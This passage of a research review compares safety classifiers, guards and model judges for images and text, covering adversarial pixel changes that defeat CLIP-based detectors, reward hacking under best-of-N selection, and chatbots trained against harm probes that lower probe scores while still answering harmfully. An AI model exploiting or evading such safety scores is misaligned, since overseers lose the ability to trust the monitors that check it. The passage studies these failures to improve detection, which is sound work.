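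Corrections that need no labels have done poorly so far. Guo and colleagues tried estimating each benchmark's share of failures from Jev's scores alone and adjusting for it, which lowered the median F1 from 0.706 to between 0.571 and 0.690. Liu and colleagues tested a method that measures a classifier's bias on a blank input and corrects for it. This slightly improved Llama Guard 3's calibration on prompts but raised its expected calibration error on answers from 0.240 to 0.306.

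A threshold also needs checking when the model is updated, though it doesn't always need to change. When Jev's developer released a new version, Lee and colleagues rescored all 4,324 test items for 14 cents. The new version confidently missed 29 harmful answers instead of 30. Their rule for choosing the threshold would have lowered it from 0.93 to 0.86, but only because of one or two of the 100 items used to set it, so they kept 0.93.

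## Do the scores survive deliberate changes and optimisation?

Similarity detectors and probes handle random noise well but fail on changes designed to fool them. In the main test of image detectors, small deliberate changes reversed nearly all the classifications of every CLIP-based detector. Even without an attacker, developers who train a generator to earn good safety scores, or who generate many outputs and keep the one with the best score, can end up favouring outputs that the detector scores wrongly.

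### Small changes to pictures

UnsafeBench also tests how stable the detectors' verdicts are. Qu and colleagues took pictures that a detector had classified correctly, made changes too small for a viewer to notice, and measured the share it still classified correctly, called its robust accuracy. They used random noise and three kinds of deliberate change, all with the same limit on how much any pixel could change. They calculated the deliberate changes from each model's internals, so they could not test GPT-4V, whose internals are not public.

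The "strongest change" in the table is the one that most worsened the performance of the CLIP-based detectors. The averages cover all four kinds of change, including noise.

| Detector | Noise, real pictures | Strongest change, real | Strongest change, AI-generated | Average, real | Average, AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 1.00 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| MultiHeaded | 1.00 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
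| Stable Diffusion filter | 1.00 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| LAION detector | 1.00 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| NudeNet | 1.00 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| InstructBLIP | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| LLaVA | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

The averages make the CLIP-based detectors look much more robust than they are. On real pictures, the Stable Diffusion filter kept 100% of its correct verdicts under noise and 60%, 5% and 0% under the three deliberate changes, an average of 41%. Without the noise, the average would be 22%. Even 22% overstates its robustness, because someone trying to evade a detector needs only one change that works.

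LLaVA's advantage could likewise come partly from a less effective attack. Its lowest robust accuracy was 0.46 on real pictures and 0.47 on AI-generated ones, under a different change from the one that defeated the CLIP-based detectors. LLaVA also outputs its classification as text, so Qu and colleagues had to calculate the changes differently.

Random noise does so little because its effects mostly cancel out. Suppose a detector multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by 0.001 or −0.001 and adds up the results, and each pixel value can change by 0.01. If every change pushes the score in the same direction, the score moves by 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.1. If the changes go up or down at random, the score typically moves by only √10,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.001. Real detectors are more complicated, but many behave roughly like this when the changes are very small. Testing a detector with random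 noise therefore shows almost nothing about how it responds to deliberate changes.

Qu and colleagues conclude that detectors built on a large pre-trained model such as CLIP are more robust than NudeNet, which was trained from scratch. This held under the mildest deliberate change, where the CLIP-based detectors kept 50% to 71% of their correct verdicts on real pictures and NudeNet kept 11%. Under the strongest change, none of the detectors kept more than 0.3%.

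Deliberate changes altered the detectors' classifications more easily on AI-generated pictures than on real ones. Under the mildest deliberate change, the Stable Diffusion filter's robust accuracy was 0.60 on real pictures and 0.35 on generated ones. The detectors tended to be less confident about generated pictures even before they were altered, so smaller changes were enough to flip the classification.

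Qu and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaVA on UnsafeBench's labelled pictures. The fine-tuned model's robust accuracy averaged 0.95 on the benchmark's test pictures and was at least 0.92 under each of the four changes. On AI-generated pictures from another dataset, the average was 0.91. Such a large gain is surprising because the training pictures had not been deliberately altered, and a stronger attack might reduce it.

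### One public encoder, many detectors

Many of these detectors use CLIP, which is public and differentiable, so an attacker can calculate how a tiny change to each pixel would move an image's embedding. The attacker can then alter the image to change its embedding without knowing a detector's stored concepts, labels or threshold. Any detector that relies on the same embedding receives the same misleading input.

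In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) altered explicit pictures to evade the LAION detector, using only its public CLIP encoder and no information about the probe on top. The share that the detector caught fell from 99.6% to 28.2%, and to zero when they also used the probe. Keeping a probe secret would therefore help a little, but LAION's probe is public too. The Stable Diffusion developers hid their list of concepts, but this offered little protection for the same reason.

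By then, LAION had used this detector to remove 176 million pictures from a version of its collection intended for research. A manipulated picture could have stayed in and ended up in the training data of new models. Other CLIP-based detectors may not share this weakness, because changes calculated for one version of CLIP may work less well on another.

### Training CLIP to resist changes

Croce and colleagues also tested a defence called adversarial training, in which a model learns from deliberately altered pictures. Their main version trains a copy of CLIP's image encoder, $\phi$, to give an altered picture the embedding that the original encoder, $\phi_{\text{orig}}$, gave the unaltered one. For a picture $x$ and a change $\delta$ no larger than $\epsilon$, the training penalty is

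$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x) - \phi(x+\delta)\big\|^2.$$

Because of the maximum, training always counters the most damaging change found. The method needs no labels, and the encoder still works with CLIP's text embeddings because the new embeddings stay close to the old ones.

They used the result as a similarity detector, which gave each new picture the label of the most similar picture in a small labelled set. This set was less than 1% of the size of the LAION detector's training data. They also combined this detector with LAION's, flagging a picture if either one flagged it. The table shows the share of pictures classified correctly. The altered pictures were calculated using only the encoders.

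| Detector | Safe | Explicit | Safe, altered | Explicit, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION detector | 98.2% | 99.6% | 13.1% | 28.2% |
| Ordinary CLIP with stored examples | 95.4% | 99.4% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Adversarially trained CLIP with stored examples | 92.2% | 98.4% | 56.4% | 82.8% |
| LAION and adversarially trained CLIP combined | 89.6% | 99.8% | 9.3% | 91.0% |

After adversarial training, the detector caught 82.8% of altered explicit pictures, up from 4.2%, while its recall on unaltered ones fell by only one percentage point. The alterations could be about three times as large as those in UnsafeBench, which makes the result more impressive. The 91.0% for the combined detector is a cautious estimate because it comes from attacking each part separately, whereas a single altered picture would have to fool both at once.

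The combined detector wrongly flagged 10.4% of unaltered safe pictures, compared with 1.8% for the LAION detector alone. If one picture in a hundred were explicit, about 9% of the combined detector's flags would be correct, compared with about 36% of the LAION detector's. Deliberate changes to safe pictures also made the combined detector wrongly flag more than 90% of them. Someone could exploit this to get another person's harmless pictures removed.

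Croce and colleagues consider the extra false alarms acceptable for cleaning training data, where losing an image matters little. False alarms would be a bigger concern for a platform that removes its users' photos.

### Pressure without an attacker

Optimisation can exploit a score's errors even if nobody intends it to. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. When a developer generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest reward score, that answer is probably one the reward model overrates. The effect grows with the number of answers generated.

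A 2023 paper by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, the best-known early evidence on reward over-optimisation, found that pushing too hard for a high reward score can eventually lower true quality. Khalaf and colleagues later proved that, for a broad class of selection methods, true quality can change direction at most once as selection gets stronger. It may keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

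Optimising for an image-preference score can produce flawed pictures that score highly, though the evidence concerns picture quality rather than safety. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), an image generator trained to raise its HPSv2 score kept gaining points even as its pictures turned garish after about 160 training steps. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) shows a picture optimised for the newer HPSv3 that scores highly but leaves out details the prompt asked for.

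*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) investigated the cause using 202 pairs of pictures in which one had a visible flaw, such as an extra limb. HPS gave the intact picture the higher score in only 53% of pairs and ImageReward in 66%, so training on these scores does little to discourage such flaws. Combining HPS with an object detector helped only partly. Training on HPS still raised the generator's realism score on a separate benchmark from 0.36 to 0.45.

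Developers now add separate checks for known exploits, but these work only for failures that someone has already noticed. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes penalties for unrequested garbled text and for photorealism when the prompt asks for a cartoon.

### Choosing the best answer that passes a filter

A common arrangement for chatbots is to generate several answers, discard those that a safety filter rejects, and return the remaining answer with the highest reward score. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, show how this can magnify the filter's mistakes. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's answers are harmful but pass the filter, and the reward model scores them above every safe answer. The chance of returning a harmful answer from $N$ candidates is then

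$$1-(1-0.01)^N,$$

which is 1% for one candidate, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. The filter's average accuracy is the same throughout. What matters is how highly the reward model scores the few harmful answers that get through. Even a well-calibrated judge such as Jev passes some harmful answers with high confidence, so good calibration doesn't remove this risk.

Wachi and colleagues tested the effect on 714 harmful prompts, with up to 256 candidate answers to each. Llama Guard 3 filtered the candidates, and a separate classifier judged whether the returned answers were unsafe. With one candidate per prompt, 9.1% of the returned answers were unsafe. With 256, the share rose to 13.4% when the Beaver reward model chose the answer but fell to 6.8% when a Skywork model did.

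The candidates and the filter were the same for Beaver and Skywork, so the difference came from the reward model. In 1.6% of cases, only unsafe answers had passed the filter. The rest of the unsafe results came from the reward model scoring an unsafe answer above a safe one, which happened in 11.7% of cases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork. A likely reason is that Beaver is the helpfulness model from Safe RLHF, which used a separate cost model for harm. Skywork was trained on general preference data, which also favour safe answers.

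One remedy is to choose less greedily. Khalaf and colleagues study a method that picks answer $i$, with reward score $r_i$, with probability

$$\frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda r_j}}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the top-scoring answer is chosen about 67% of the time. A larger $\lambda$ brings the method closer to always choosing it. In robot control, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that this kind of selection helps only modestly. Wachi and colleagues' cautious method limited the damage with Beaver, because caution helps when the reward model favours unsafe answers. It gets in the way when the model favours safe ones, and with Skywork the method returned more unsafe answers than taking the top-scoring one (8.7% against 6.8%).

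An operator can also measure the problem directly. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes taking a set of answers whose quality is known, checking whether the highest-scoring ones are the best, and using the result to limit the number of candidates. This requires labelled answers, which users of off-the-shelf scores often lack.

### Training a model against a safety detector

Training can exploit a detector more than selection can, because training changes what the model produces. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests this with probes that detect harmfulness in a chatbot's internal states. Two chatbots that initially answered harmful requests readily were trained to get low harm scores from the probe.

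When the probe stayed fixed, the training penalty fell to zero, so the probe rated the chatbots' answers as safe by a comfortable margin. But the answers were still harmful, scoring above 0.40 on a standard scale from 0 to 1. Training had changed the chatbots' internal states but hadn't changed their behaviour enough to make the answers safe.

Updating the probe after every training step worked much better. Harmfulness fell substantially, and the selected versions kept at least 95% of their performance on general tests. But they rarely refused outright. One treated a question about making a bomb as a request for a "bomb dish" and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, and a large share of other answers were broken text. An answer could get a low harm score without being a good answer. New probes trained on the finished models detected harmfulness about as well as before (an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90),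 so the information was still present in the internal states.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, had a milder result with a fixed probe. They used it to choose the least and most toxic of five answers to each prompt, then trained a small language model to prefer the least toxic one. The share of toxic answers fell from 23% to 14%, and the probe still detected toxicity well after training, with an AUC of 0.977. The model may not have learned to evade the probe because the probe only ranked finished answers, whereas in the other study the training could calculate how to change the internal states to lower the probe's score. The evidence is thin because it comes from one training run and 100 test prompts, and the classifier that measured toxicity had also labelled the probe's training data.

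Image generators raise the same concern. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Lee, 2026) trains a small controller to steer a generator away from unsafe pictures, using a safety score from NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation service. Added rewards for attractive pictures and for matching the prompt keep quality from collapsing, but they do not correct the detectors' mistakes. The controller can only weaken parts of a picture that the generator associates with an unsafe concept, so it has less room to exploit NudeNet than a fully retrained generator would. Caution is still warranted because UnsafeBench's results show that pictures NudeNet misjudges lie very close to ones it classifies correctly.

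## Are purpose-trained classifiers and model judges more reliable, and at what cost?

Purpose-trained classifiers and model judges usually cover more kinds of harm than off-the-shelf scores, but neither is always reliable. Purpose-trained classifiers lose much of their accuracy when the pictures or the policy differ from those they were trained on. Model judges can apply a new policy without retraining, but their accuracy depends on how the prompt is worded, and the most careful methods take from several seconds to over 90 seconds per picture. On familiar content, a small classifier or a probe trained on good labels is nearly as accurate as both and uses a fraction of the computation.

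### How guards and judges reach a verdict

A small purpose-trained classifier such as NudeNet takes an image and returns scores for a fixed set of labels. Newer guards such as Llama Guard and LlavaGuard take a prompt containing a list of prohibited categories and the item to check. They return a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe", usually with a category and sometimes with an explanation.

An operator can calculate a harm score from the probabilities that the guard assigns to "safe" and "unsafe". If "unsafe" gets 0.60 and "safe" gets 0.20, the score is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. Guo and colleagues point out that Llama Guard can produce a score this way, but only for one label per call.

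The table compares four guards, based on descriptions by Piao and colleagues and in *KidsNanny* and *SafeVision*.

| Guard | Underlying model | Coverage | What an operator can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Llama | 14 categories | Exempt a category |
| LlavaGuard | LLaVA (7 billion parameters in version 1.2) | 9 categories | Exempt a category or adjust its rules |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Gemma 3 (4 billion) | Sexual, violent and dangerous content | Edit the prompt or move the threshold |
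| SafeVision | InternVL2.5 (2 or 8 billion) | 9 categories | Describe new categories in the prompt |

All four need labelled examples, but people don't have to write every label. SafeVision used a retrained SigLIP model to find possibly harmful pictures in LAION-400M. It then used four vision-language models to check whether each picture fitted its category, and kept the picture only if all four agreed. This saves labour but probably removes difficult pictures on which the models disagree.

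SafeVision's training also gives the verdict more weight than the explanation. If $\ell_t$ is the penalty for word fragment $t$ of the reply and $w_t$ is its weight, the total penalty is

$$\frac{\sum_t w_t\,\ell_t}{\sum_t w_t}.$$

In a reply with one verdict fragment and 20 explanation fragments, equal weights would give the verdict about 5% of the total. Giving the verdict a weight of 5 would raise its share to 20%. The developers found that raising the weight helped at first, but too high a weight made the guard less accurate.

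A model judge needs no labelled examples for training, only a written policy. The operator still needs labels to find out how often the judge is wrong, and has to run a large model for every verdict.

### Three training methods on the same labels

Qu and colleagues compared three training methods, using 80% of the UnsafeBench pictures for training and the rest for testing. The first trained 11 probes on CLIP embeddings, one for each category of harm. The second left CLIP unchanged and learned text prompts for each category, much as Q16 does. The third fine-tuned the vision-language model LLaVA by training a small set of additional weights.

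The training examples for the fine-tuned LLaVA shuffled the categories in the prompt and left some out, to teach the model to follow the list it was given instead of memorising which pictures were unsafe. Additional examples paired an unsafe picture with a policy that didn't prohibit it, and were labelled "safe".

The table gives F1 scores on the UnsafeBench test pictures and five outside datasets. GPT-4V, a model judge, had no training on these labels.

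| Test set | Probes on CLIP | Learned prompts for CLIP | Fine-tuned LLaVA | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnsafeBench | 0.859 | 0.687 | 0.844 | 0.717 |
| Moral ratings (SMID) | 0.365 | 0.623 | 0.557 | 0.532 |
| AI-generated pictures | 0.654 | 0.500 | 0.675 | 0.577 |
| Nudity | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 | 0.991 |
| Self-harm | 0.801 | 0.971 | 0.948 | 0.924 |
| Violent behaviour | 0.740 | 0.931 | 0.908 | 0.921 |
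| Outside average, as published | 0.752 | 0.802 | 0.836 | 0.830 |
| Outside average, recalculated | 0.703 | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.789 |

On familiar pictures, the probes did slightly better than the fine-tuned LLaVA, and both did far better than GPT-4V. On the outside datasets, the probes' published average fell to 0.752, while LLaVA's stayed at 0.836. An operator who tested only on familiar pictures would therefore have chosen the probes, which generalized worst.

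The last row gives the plain means of the five scores, which differ from three of the published averages. LLaVA ranks first and the probes last by either measure. By the plain means, the learned prompts come within about one point of LLaVA and beat GPT-4V. CLIP's embeddings can therefore support a detector that works on new data, and the probes may do poorly because they fit details specific to UnsafeBench.

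The labels made a large difference. Without fine-tuning, LLaVA had an F1 score of only 0.549 on the whole UnsafeBench collection.

### Accuracy, speed and price

*KidsNanny* measures both accuracy and speed on UnsafeBench's 1,054 sexual images, using a single graphics card. The company that sells the KidsNanny system ran the test, so the results for its own product need independent confirmation. The false positive rates below are calculated from the published figures.

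| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falconsai | 40.7% | 7% | 56.3% | 7.3 ms |
| Freepik | 76.1% | 21% | 81.1% | 15.5 ms |
| NudeNet | 78.2% | 51% | 76.0% | 35 ms |
| KidsNanny, visual stage | 89.0% | 36% | 85.4% | 11.7 ms |
| KidsNanny, both stages | 89.3% | 33% | 86.2% | 120 ms |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 93.6% | about 90% | 76.7% | 1,136 ms |
| LlavaGuard | 83.0% | 25% | 84.6% | 4,138 ms |

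ShieldGemma 2 had the highest recall only because it flagged almost every picture. About 65% of the pictures it flagged were unsafe, which is also the share in the whole set. A stricter threshold might have made it more useful.

LlavaGuard caught 7 percentage points more unsafe pictures than Freepik, a small purpose-trained classifier, and raised slightly more false alarms. It also took 267 times as long. Processing a million pictures one at a time would take Freepik about four hours and LlavaGuard about 48 days. For a single well-defined category such as sexual images, a small classifier may be the better choice.

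Large guards can be much faster than this. SafeVision takes 0.313 seconds (the figure in the introduction) when it includes an explanation, but only 0.065 seconds when it outputs just a label. In the same tests, the LAION detector took 0.096 seconds and NudeNet took 0.034. A large guard that outputs only a label can therefore be about as fast as a CLIP-based detector, though it needs more memory.

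*SafeVision* reports the following accuracy and speed for guards and a judge that follow a written policy.

| Model | SafeVision's two benchmarks | UnsafeBench | LlavaGuard's dataset | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeVision, 8 billion parameters | 92.0%, 91.3% | 71.4% | 79.5% | 0.313 s |
| GPT-4o | 83.4%, 75.8% | 70.3% | 65.8% | 5.011 s |
| LlavaGuard, 34 billion | 72.7%, 54.5% | 61.6% | 68.8% | 2.184 s |
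| Llama Guard 3, 11 billion | 28.4%, 47.5% | 48.4% | 21.4% | 0.417 s |

SafeVision beat GPT-4o by 9 and 16 points on benchmarks made by SafeVision's own developers, but by only one point on UnsafeBench. Its advantage in speed is therefore better established than its advantage in accuracy. GPT-4o is also no longer a leading model.

Commercial judges charge for every picture. When Qu and colleagues tested GPT-4V, 1,000 pictures cost about $20 and took 50 minutes. GPT-4V's overall F1 score was 0.709. Q16 and NudeNet are free to download, and flagging a picture if either one flagged it gave an F1 score of 0.665 on the categories they cover. Paying for GPT-4V therefore brought only a slightly higher score in this test, though prices and models have changed since.

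### When the policy changes

A guard can do well on its developers' benchmark mainly because it has learned their policy. Piao and colleagues compared QwenGuard-7B, a guard from the LlavaGuard project, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model of the same size. The guard scored 84.6 to the general model's 57.1 on LlavaGuard's benchmark, but only 43.6 to 41.7 on UnsafeBench. Two other guards, ShieldGemma 2 and Llama Guard, scored 47.3 and 22.7 on UnsafeBench.

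The guard also did worse on ordinary questions about pictures. On BLINK, a test of visual perception, it scored 12, compared with 55 for the general model. In one published example, the guard was asked how many cars were approaching and replied with a safety assessment. This matters for moderation because a guard that doesn't follow its instructions is also unlikely to follow a new policy.

The five-policy test described in the introduction measured this directly with 62 pairs of pictures, each an unsafe picture and an edited copy without the harmful detail. Averaged over the five policies, QwenGuard-7B scored 32.8 and the general model 48.7. The best existing guard, LlavaGuard-7B, scored 44.2.

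The training method explains part of the problem. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate labelled answers, but Piao and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when the verdict in its own written answer is right under the stated policy. With the same training data as QwenGuard, this raised the UnsafeBench score from 43.6 to 62.4 but lowered the score on LlavaGuard's benchmark from 84.6 to 71.8. A fuller version, which first learned to describe the harmful content of about 100,000 pictures, reached 72.2 on UnsafeBench.

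Reinforcement learning helped much less with policy changes. The model trained on QwenGuard's data scored 45.6 on the five policies, below the general model's 48.7. Training on edited pairs of pictures raised this to 49.4, a gain too small to mean much on 62 pairs. This version still flagged 46% of the pictures under the policy that allowed everything. The configurable reward model described earlier similarly kept enforcing rules that its developers had deleted.

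### Turning rules into simple conditions

A general judge may follow a policy better if it doesn't have to apply the whole policy at once. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling*, describe CLUE, a method that breaks each rule into conditions a vision-language model can check:

1. A language model rewrites vague rules in more objective terms. For example, a rule against people in swimwear with their legs apart "in a suggestive way" becomes a rule against an angle of more than 90 degrees.
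2. CLIP compares the picture with each rule, and CLUE skips rules with a similarity below 0.22.
3. A language model splits each rule into conditions. A rule against fatal injuries requires a visible person or animal, visible bloody injuries, and injuries severe enough to suggest imminent death. This step needs doing only once per rule.
4. The judge answers "yes" or "no" to each condition, and CLUE reads the probability of "yes".
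5. If that probability is inconclusive, the judge reasons in text before answering.

CLIP is used here only to select rules for closer review. In tests, the 0.22 threshold removed 67% of the rules and kept 96.6% of those that the images violated.

In step 4, a fixed threshold of 0.5 would work badly because some answers seem unlikely to the model whatever the picture shows. CLUE therefore asks the same question without the picture. Let $p$ be the probability of "yes" with the picture and $p_0$ the probability without it. CLUE rejects the condition if

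$$p-p_0 < -0.3\,p_0$$

and accepts it if

$$p-p_0 > 0.8\,(1-p_0).$$

If $p_0$ is 0.2, CLUE rejects the condition when $p$ is below 0.14 and accepts it when $p$ is above 0.84. If $p$ is between these values, CLUE can cover the relevant part of the picture and measure how far the probability falls. A large fall suggests that the model was responding to the right object. If the result is still unclear, CLUE moves to step 5.

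Wang and colleagues tested CLUE on about 700 AI-generated pictures that broke one of 14 rules and about 700 that nearly did. The false positive rates below are calculated from recall and accuracy, assuming equal numbers of safe and unsafe pictures.

| Detector | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Q16, two versions | 30–32% | 5–10% |
| Stable Diffusion filter | 26% | 2% |
| LAION detector, two versions | 40–42% | 18–20% |
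| LlavaGuard, two prompts | 24–26% | 4–5% |
| InternVL2-76B with all the rules in one prompt | 80% | 9% |
| CLUE with Qwen2-VL-7B | 89% | 16% |
| CLUE with InternVL2-76B | 96% | 6% |

The low recall of the older detectors is weak evidence of how well they do their intended jobs. The rules prohibit pictures of people taking a shower and of two people touching on a bed, even if they are clothed. They also cover burns, decay and fatal injuries, for which the Stable Diffusion filter has no stored concepts. The older detectors flagged few pictures of either kind, as we would expect if most of the rules fell outside their definitions of harm.

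The fairer comparison is between two ways of using InternVL2-76B, which was 85.5% accurate with all the rules in one prompt and 94.8% accurate with CLUE.

Precise rules also make the task easier. Accuracy on the swimwear rule was 74% with the vague wording and 98% with the 90-degree limit, though each version was tested on a different set of 100 generated pictures. A model can therefore apply the precise rule, but the 90-degree limit may not match what people find sexually suggestive.

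CLUE is far too slow to check every upload on a large platform. It took 22 seconds per image with an 8-billion-parameter model on one graphics card, and 102 seconds with InternVL2-76B on four. Wang and colleagues suggest using CLUE instead of human labellers to label training data for a smaller model, which would then run the routine checks.

### Real regulations and a SigLIP 2 baseline

*Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on longer rules with conditions and exceptions, taken from American food-safety rules, New York's building code, Meta's rules for posts and the British advertising code. A detector had to identify which rule an AI-generated picture broke.

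The paper's own method, GUARDEN, turns each rule into a small program that joins simple conditions with "and", "or" and "not". At test time, an object detector, a text reader and a depth model extract evidence from the picture, and the program computes the verdict from that evidence.

One baseline used SigLIP 2 to compare each picture with descriptions of the rules. If the similarity was high enough, the system added a safety warning to a vision-language model's prompt, and that model made the final decision. This tests similarity as an aid to a judge rather than as a detector by itself. The table gives F1 scores, and every method uses Gemma 4 26B as the vision-language model.

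| Method | Food | Construction | Platform content | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | 45.4 | 78.6 | 26.6 | 57.1 |
| SigLIP 2 and a judge | 81.6 | 84.2 | 53.5 | 55.2 |
| CLUE | 71.7 | 72.1 | 57.9 | 44.2 |
| GUARDEN | 84.4 | 86.4 | 69.0 | 74.9 |

The judge with SigLIP 2 outperformed the plain judge in three of the four areas and CLUE in three. On platform content, recall rose from 16.5% to 41.8%. CLUE's weaker results here suggest that its success on short, visual rules doesn't fully carry over to legal codes.

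The SigLIP 2 baseline was much weaker on complicated rules. For construction, its F1 score fell from 92.1 on the simplest third of the rules to 49.3 on the most complicated third, while GUARDEN's fell only from 84.7 to 83.5. Similarity can show that a picture concerns a building site, but it is a poor way to check whether an exception to a rule applies.

GUARDEN's lead also depended on the judge. With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge instead of Gemma, GUARDEN scored 74.6 on platform content, compared with 73.8 for the SigLIP 2 baseline. It stayed at least 11 points ahead in the other three areas.

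GUARDEN takes an estimated 8.6 to 11.6 seconds per image, assuming that many checks run in parallel and that the system has already learned which search terms work with its object detector. The estimate excludes the time spent writing the programs beforehand.

### Where judges go wrong

Larger general models didn't solve the platform-content task. Kim and colleagues gave the rules to eight models, including Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. The models found only 17% to 27% of the violations of Meta's rules, although most found more than 80% of the construction violations. The platform pictures came from only about 50 written cases, and newer models have since replaced several of those tested. Still, the results show that a judge's accuracy in one area is a poor guide to its accuracy in another.

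Judges can also report violations that aren't there. On platform content, the plain judge wrongly reported a violation in 12.1% of the cases where a rule didn't apply, compared with 2.0% for GUARDEN. For Meta's rule on dangerous organisations, the plain judge's rate was 52.8%. Cues such as blood or a protest often led it to report violations of unrelated rules. In a similar example from Wang and colleagues, a model took blood on the ground as evidence that an animal's throat had been cut.

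The wording of the prompt matters too. Qu and colleagues gave GPT-4V three prompts. When they only asked whether a picture was safe, the model's F1 score was 0.61. Adding definitions of the prohibited categories raised the score to 0.68, and telling the model to forget its own definition of harm raised it to 0.71. For their main results, they took a majority vote over the three prompts, which made each verdict more expensive.

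A model judge may refuse to answer. Qu and colleagues counted refusals as "unsafe" because the picture had triggered the model's own safeguards. This raises recall, but it also causes a false alarm whenever the model refuses to classify a harmless picture. An operator has to decide how to treat refusals and should report how many there are.

When a judge compares two answers in the same prompt, it may favour the one that comes first. Running the comparison in both orders reveals this bias but doubles the number of judge calls. A judge that assesses one item at a time avoids this bias.

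Context can be missing or too complicated to use. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o ten times whether a picture broke a complex rule, and it gave the same wrong answer each time. It answered correctly when they asked about only one of the rule's conditions.

Purpose-trained guards also miss context, particularly when the harm is in a picture's text. *KidsNanny* includes 44 pictures whose safety depends mainly on their text, 25 of them unsafe. LlavaGuard missed 11 of the 25 and ShieldGemma 2 missed 4. KidsNanny's text reader and language model caught all 25 but wrongly flagged 8 of the 19 safe pictures. The sample is small, but it supports the earlier suggestion to use a separate text detector.

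### Guards and judges on text

The evidence for text doesn't consistently favour either guards or judges. In the Safe RLHF comparison described earlier, a general Llama model chose the safer answer about five points more often than Llama Guard 3 or ShieldGemma. But Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard confidently missed about as many harmful answers as Jev, the commercial judge that returns probabilities.

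Guo and colleagues compared Jev with ordinary model judges that write out their verdicts. They measured agreement with human labels on 1,360 chatbot answers from StrongREJECT, a test of harmful requests, using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. Jev scored 0.809, and the benchmark's judge, based on GPT-4o-mini, scored 0.811. Jev was better at ranking answers by harm, with an AUC of 0.971 against 0.929.

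Agreement differed between chatbots, which the overall figure does not show. On answers from GPT-3.5, Jev's kappa was 0.668, compared with 0.790 for the GPT-4o-mini judge. Before replacing one judge with another, an operator should therefore check agreement separately for each chatbot it will monitor.

One pass over 19 benchmarks cost $0.30 with Jev, compared with $18.96 with the judges those benchmarks normally use. Part of the difference came from expensive judges, but Jev was still 12 times cheaper overall when Guo and colleagues priced every judge at GPT-4o-mini's rates and asked Jev only one question per item. Jev usually replied in about 0.3 seconds.

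Guo and colleagues also compared Jev with two much simpler methods, a classifier based on word and character frequencies and a score based only on the length of the answer. Unlike Jev, the classifier was trained on each benchmark's labels. Jev ranked items better than both methods on 25 of 31 benchmarks, but at least one of them matched or beat it on the other six. A method can therefore do well on some of these benchmarks by spotting typical wording, as with the prompt collections discussed earlier.

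Jev's accuracy also depended on what information it received. On PrivacyLens, which tests whether a chatbot reveals private details, its AUC was 0.79 when it received only the chatbot's input and output. The AUC rose to 0.95 when Guo and colleagues added the list of details that counted as secret. A monitor in ordinary use might not have that list, so the lower figure may be more realistic.

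## Where can a cheap scorer be used, and how should it be checked?

A cheap scorer is a reasonable choice when a single mistake does little harm, as in cleaning a training set of a billion pictures, or when a better judge checks whatever it flags. Researchers also use cheap scorers to measure how often an image generator produces harmful pictures. This use needs the most care, because a change in the scorer's error rates can be mistaken for a change in the generator.

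### Filtering training data

NeMo Curator, the NVIDIA toolkit described earlier, uses LAION's probe. Its guide, NVIDIA's *NSFW Classifier*, advises users to review a sample of scores before choosing a threshold. The toolkit's default is 0.5, while *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) describes training an image generator only on pictures that scored below 0.2. More than 90% of the pictures in the source collection scored below 0.2, so the filter removed less than 10% of them. Labels would be needed to determine how many explicit pictures also scored below 0.2.

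Other developers combine several filters. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes an NSFW filter for sexual, violent and other offensive pictures, and two contrastive models that remove pictures whose captions match them poorly. The DataComp study found that matching filters can remove some groups' pictures more often than others'. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) also describes a pretrained NSFW classifier. *Yuan-TecSwin* (2025) adds a similarity detector, which takes a few dozen collected examples of illegal or meaningless pictures, finds the pictures closest to them and deletes those too.

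If 1% of a billion pictures are harmful, a filter with 90% recall leaves a million harmful ones in the collection. If its false positive rate is 5%, it also deletes about 50 million harmless pictures, a loss the developer may hardly notice.

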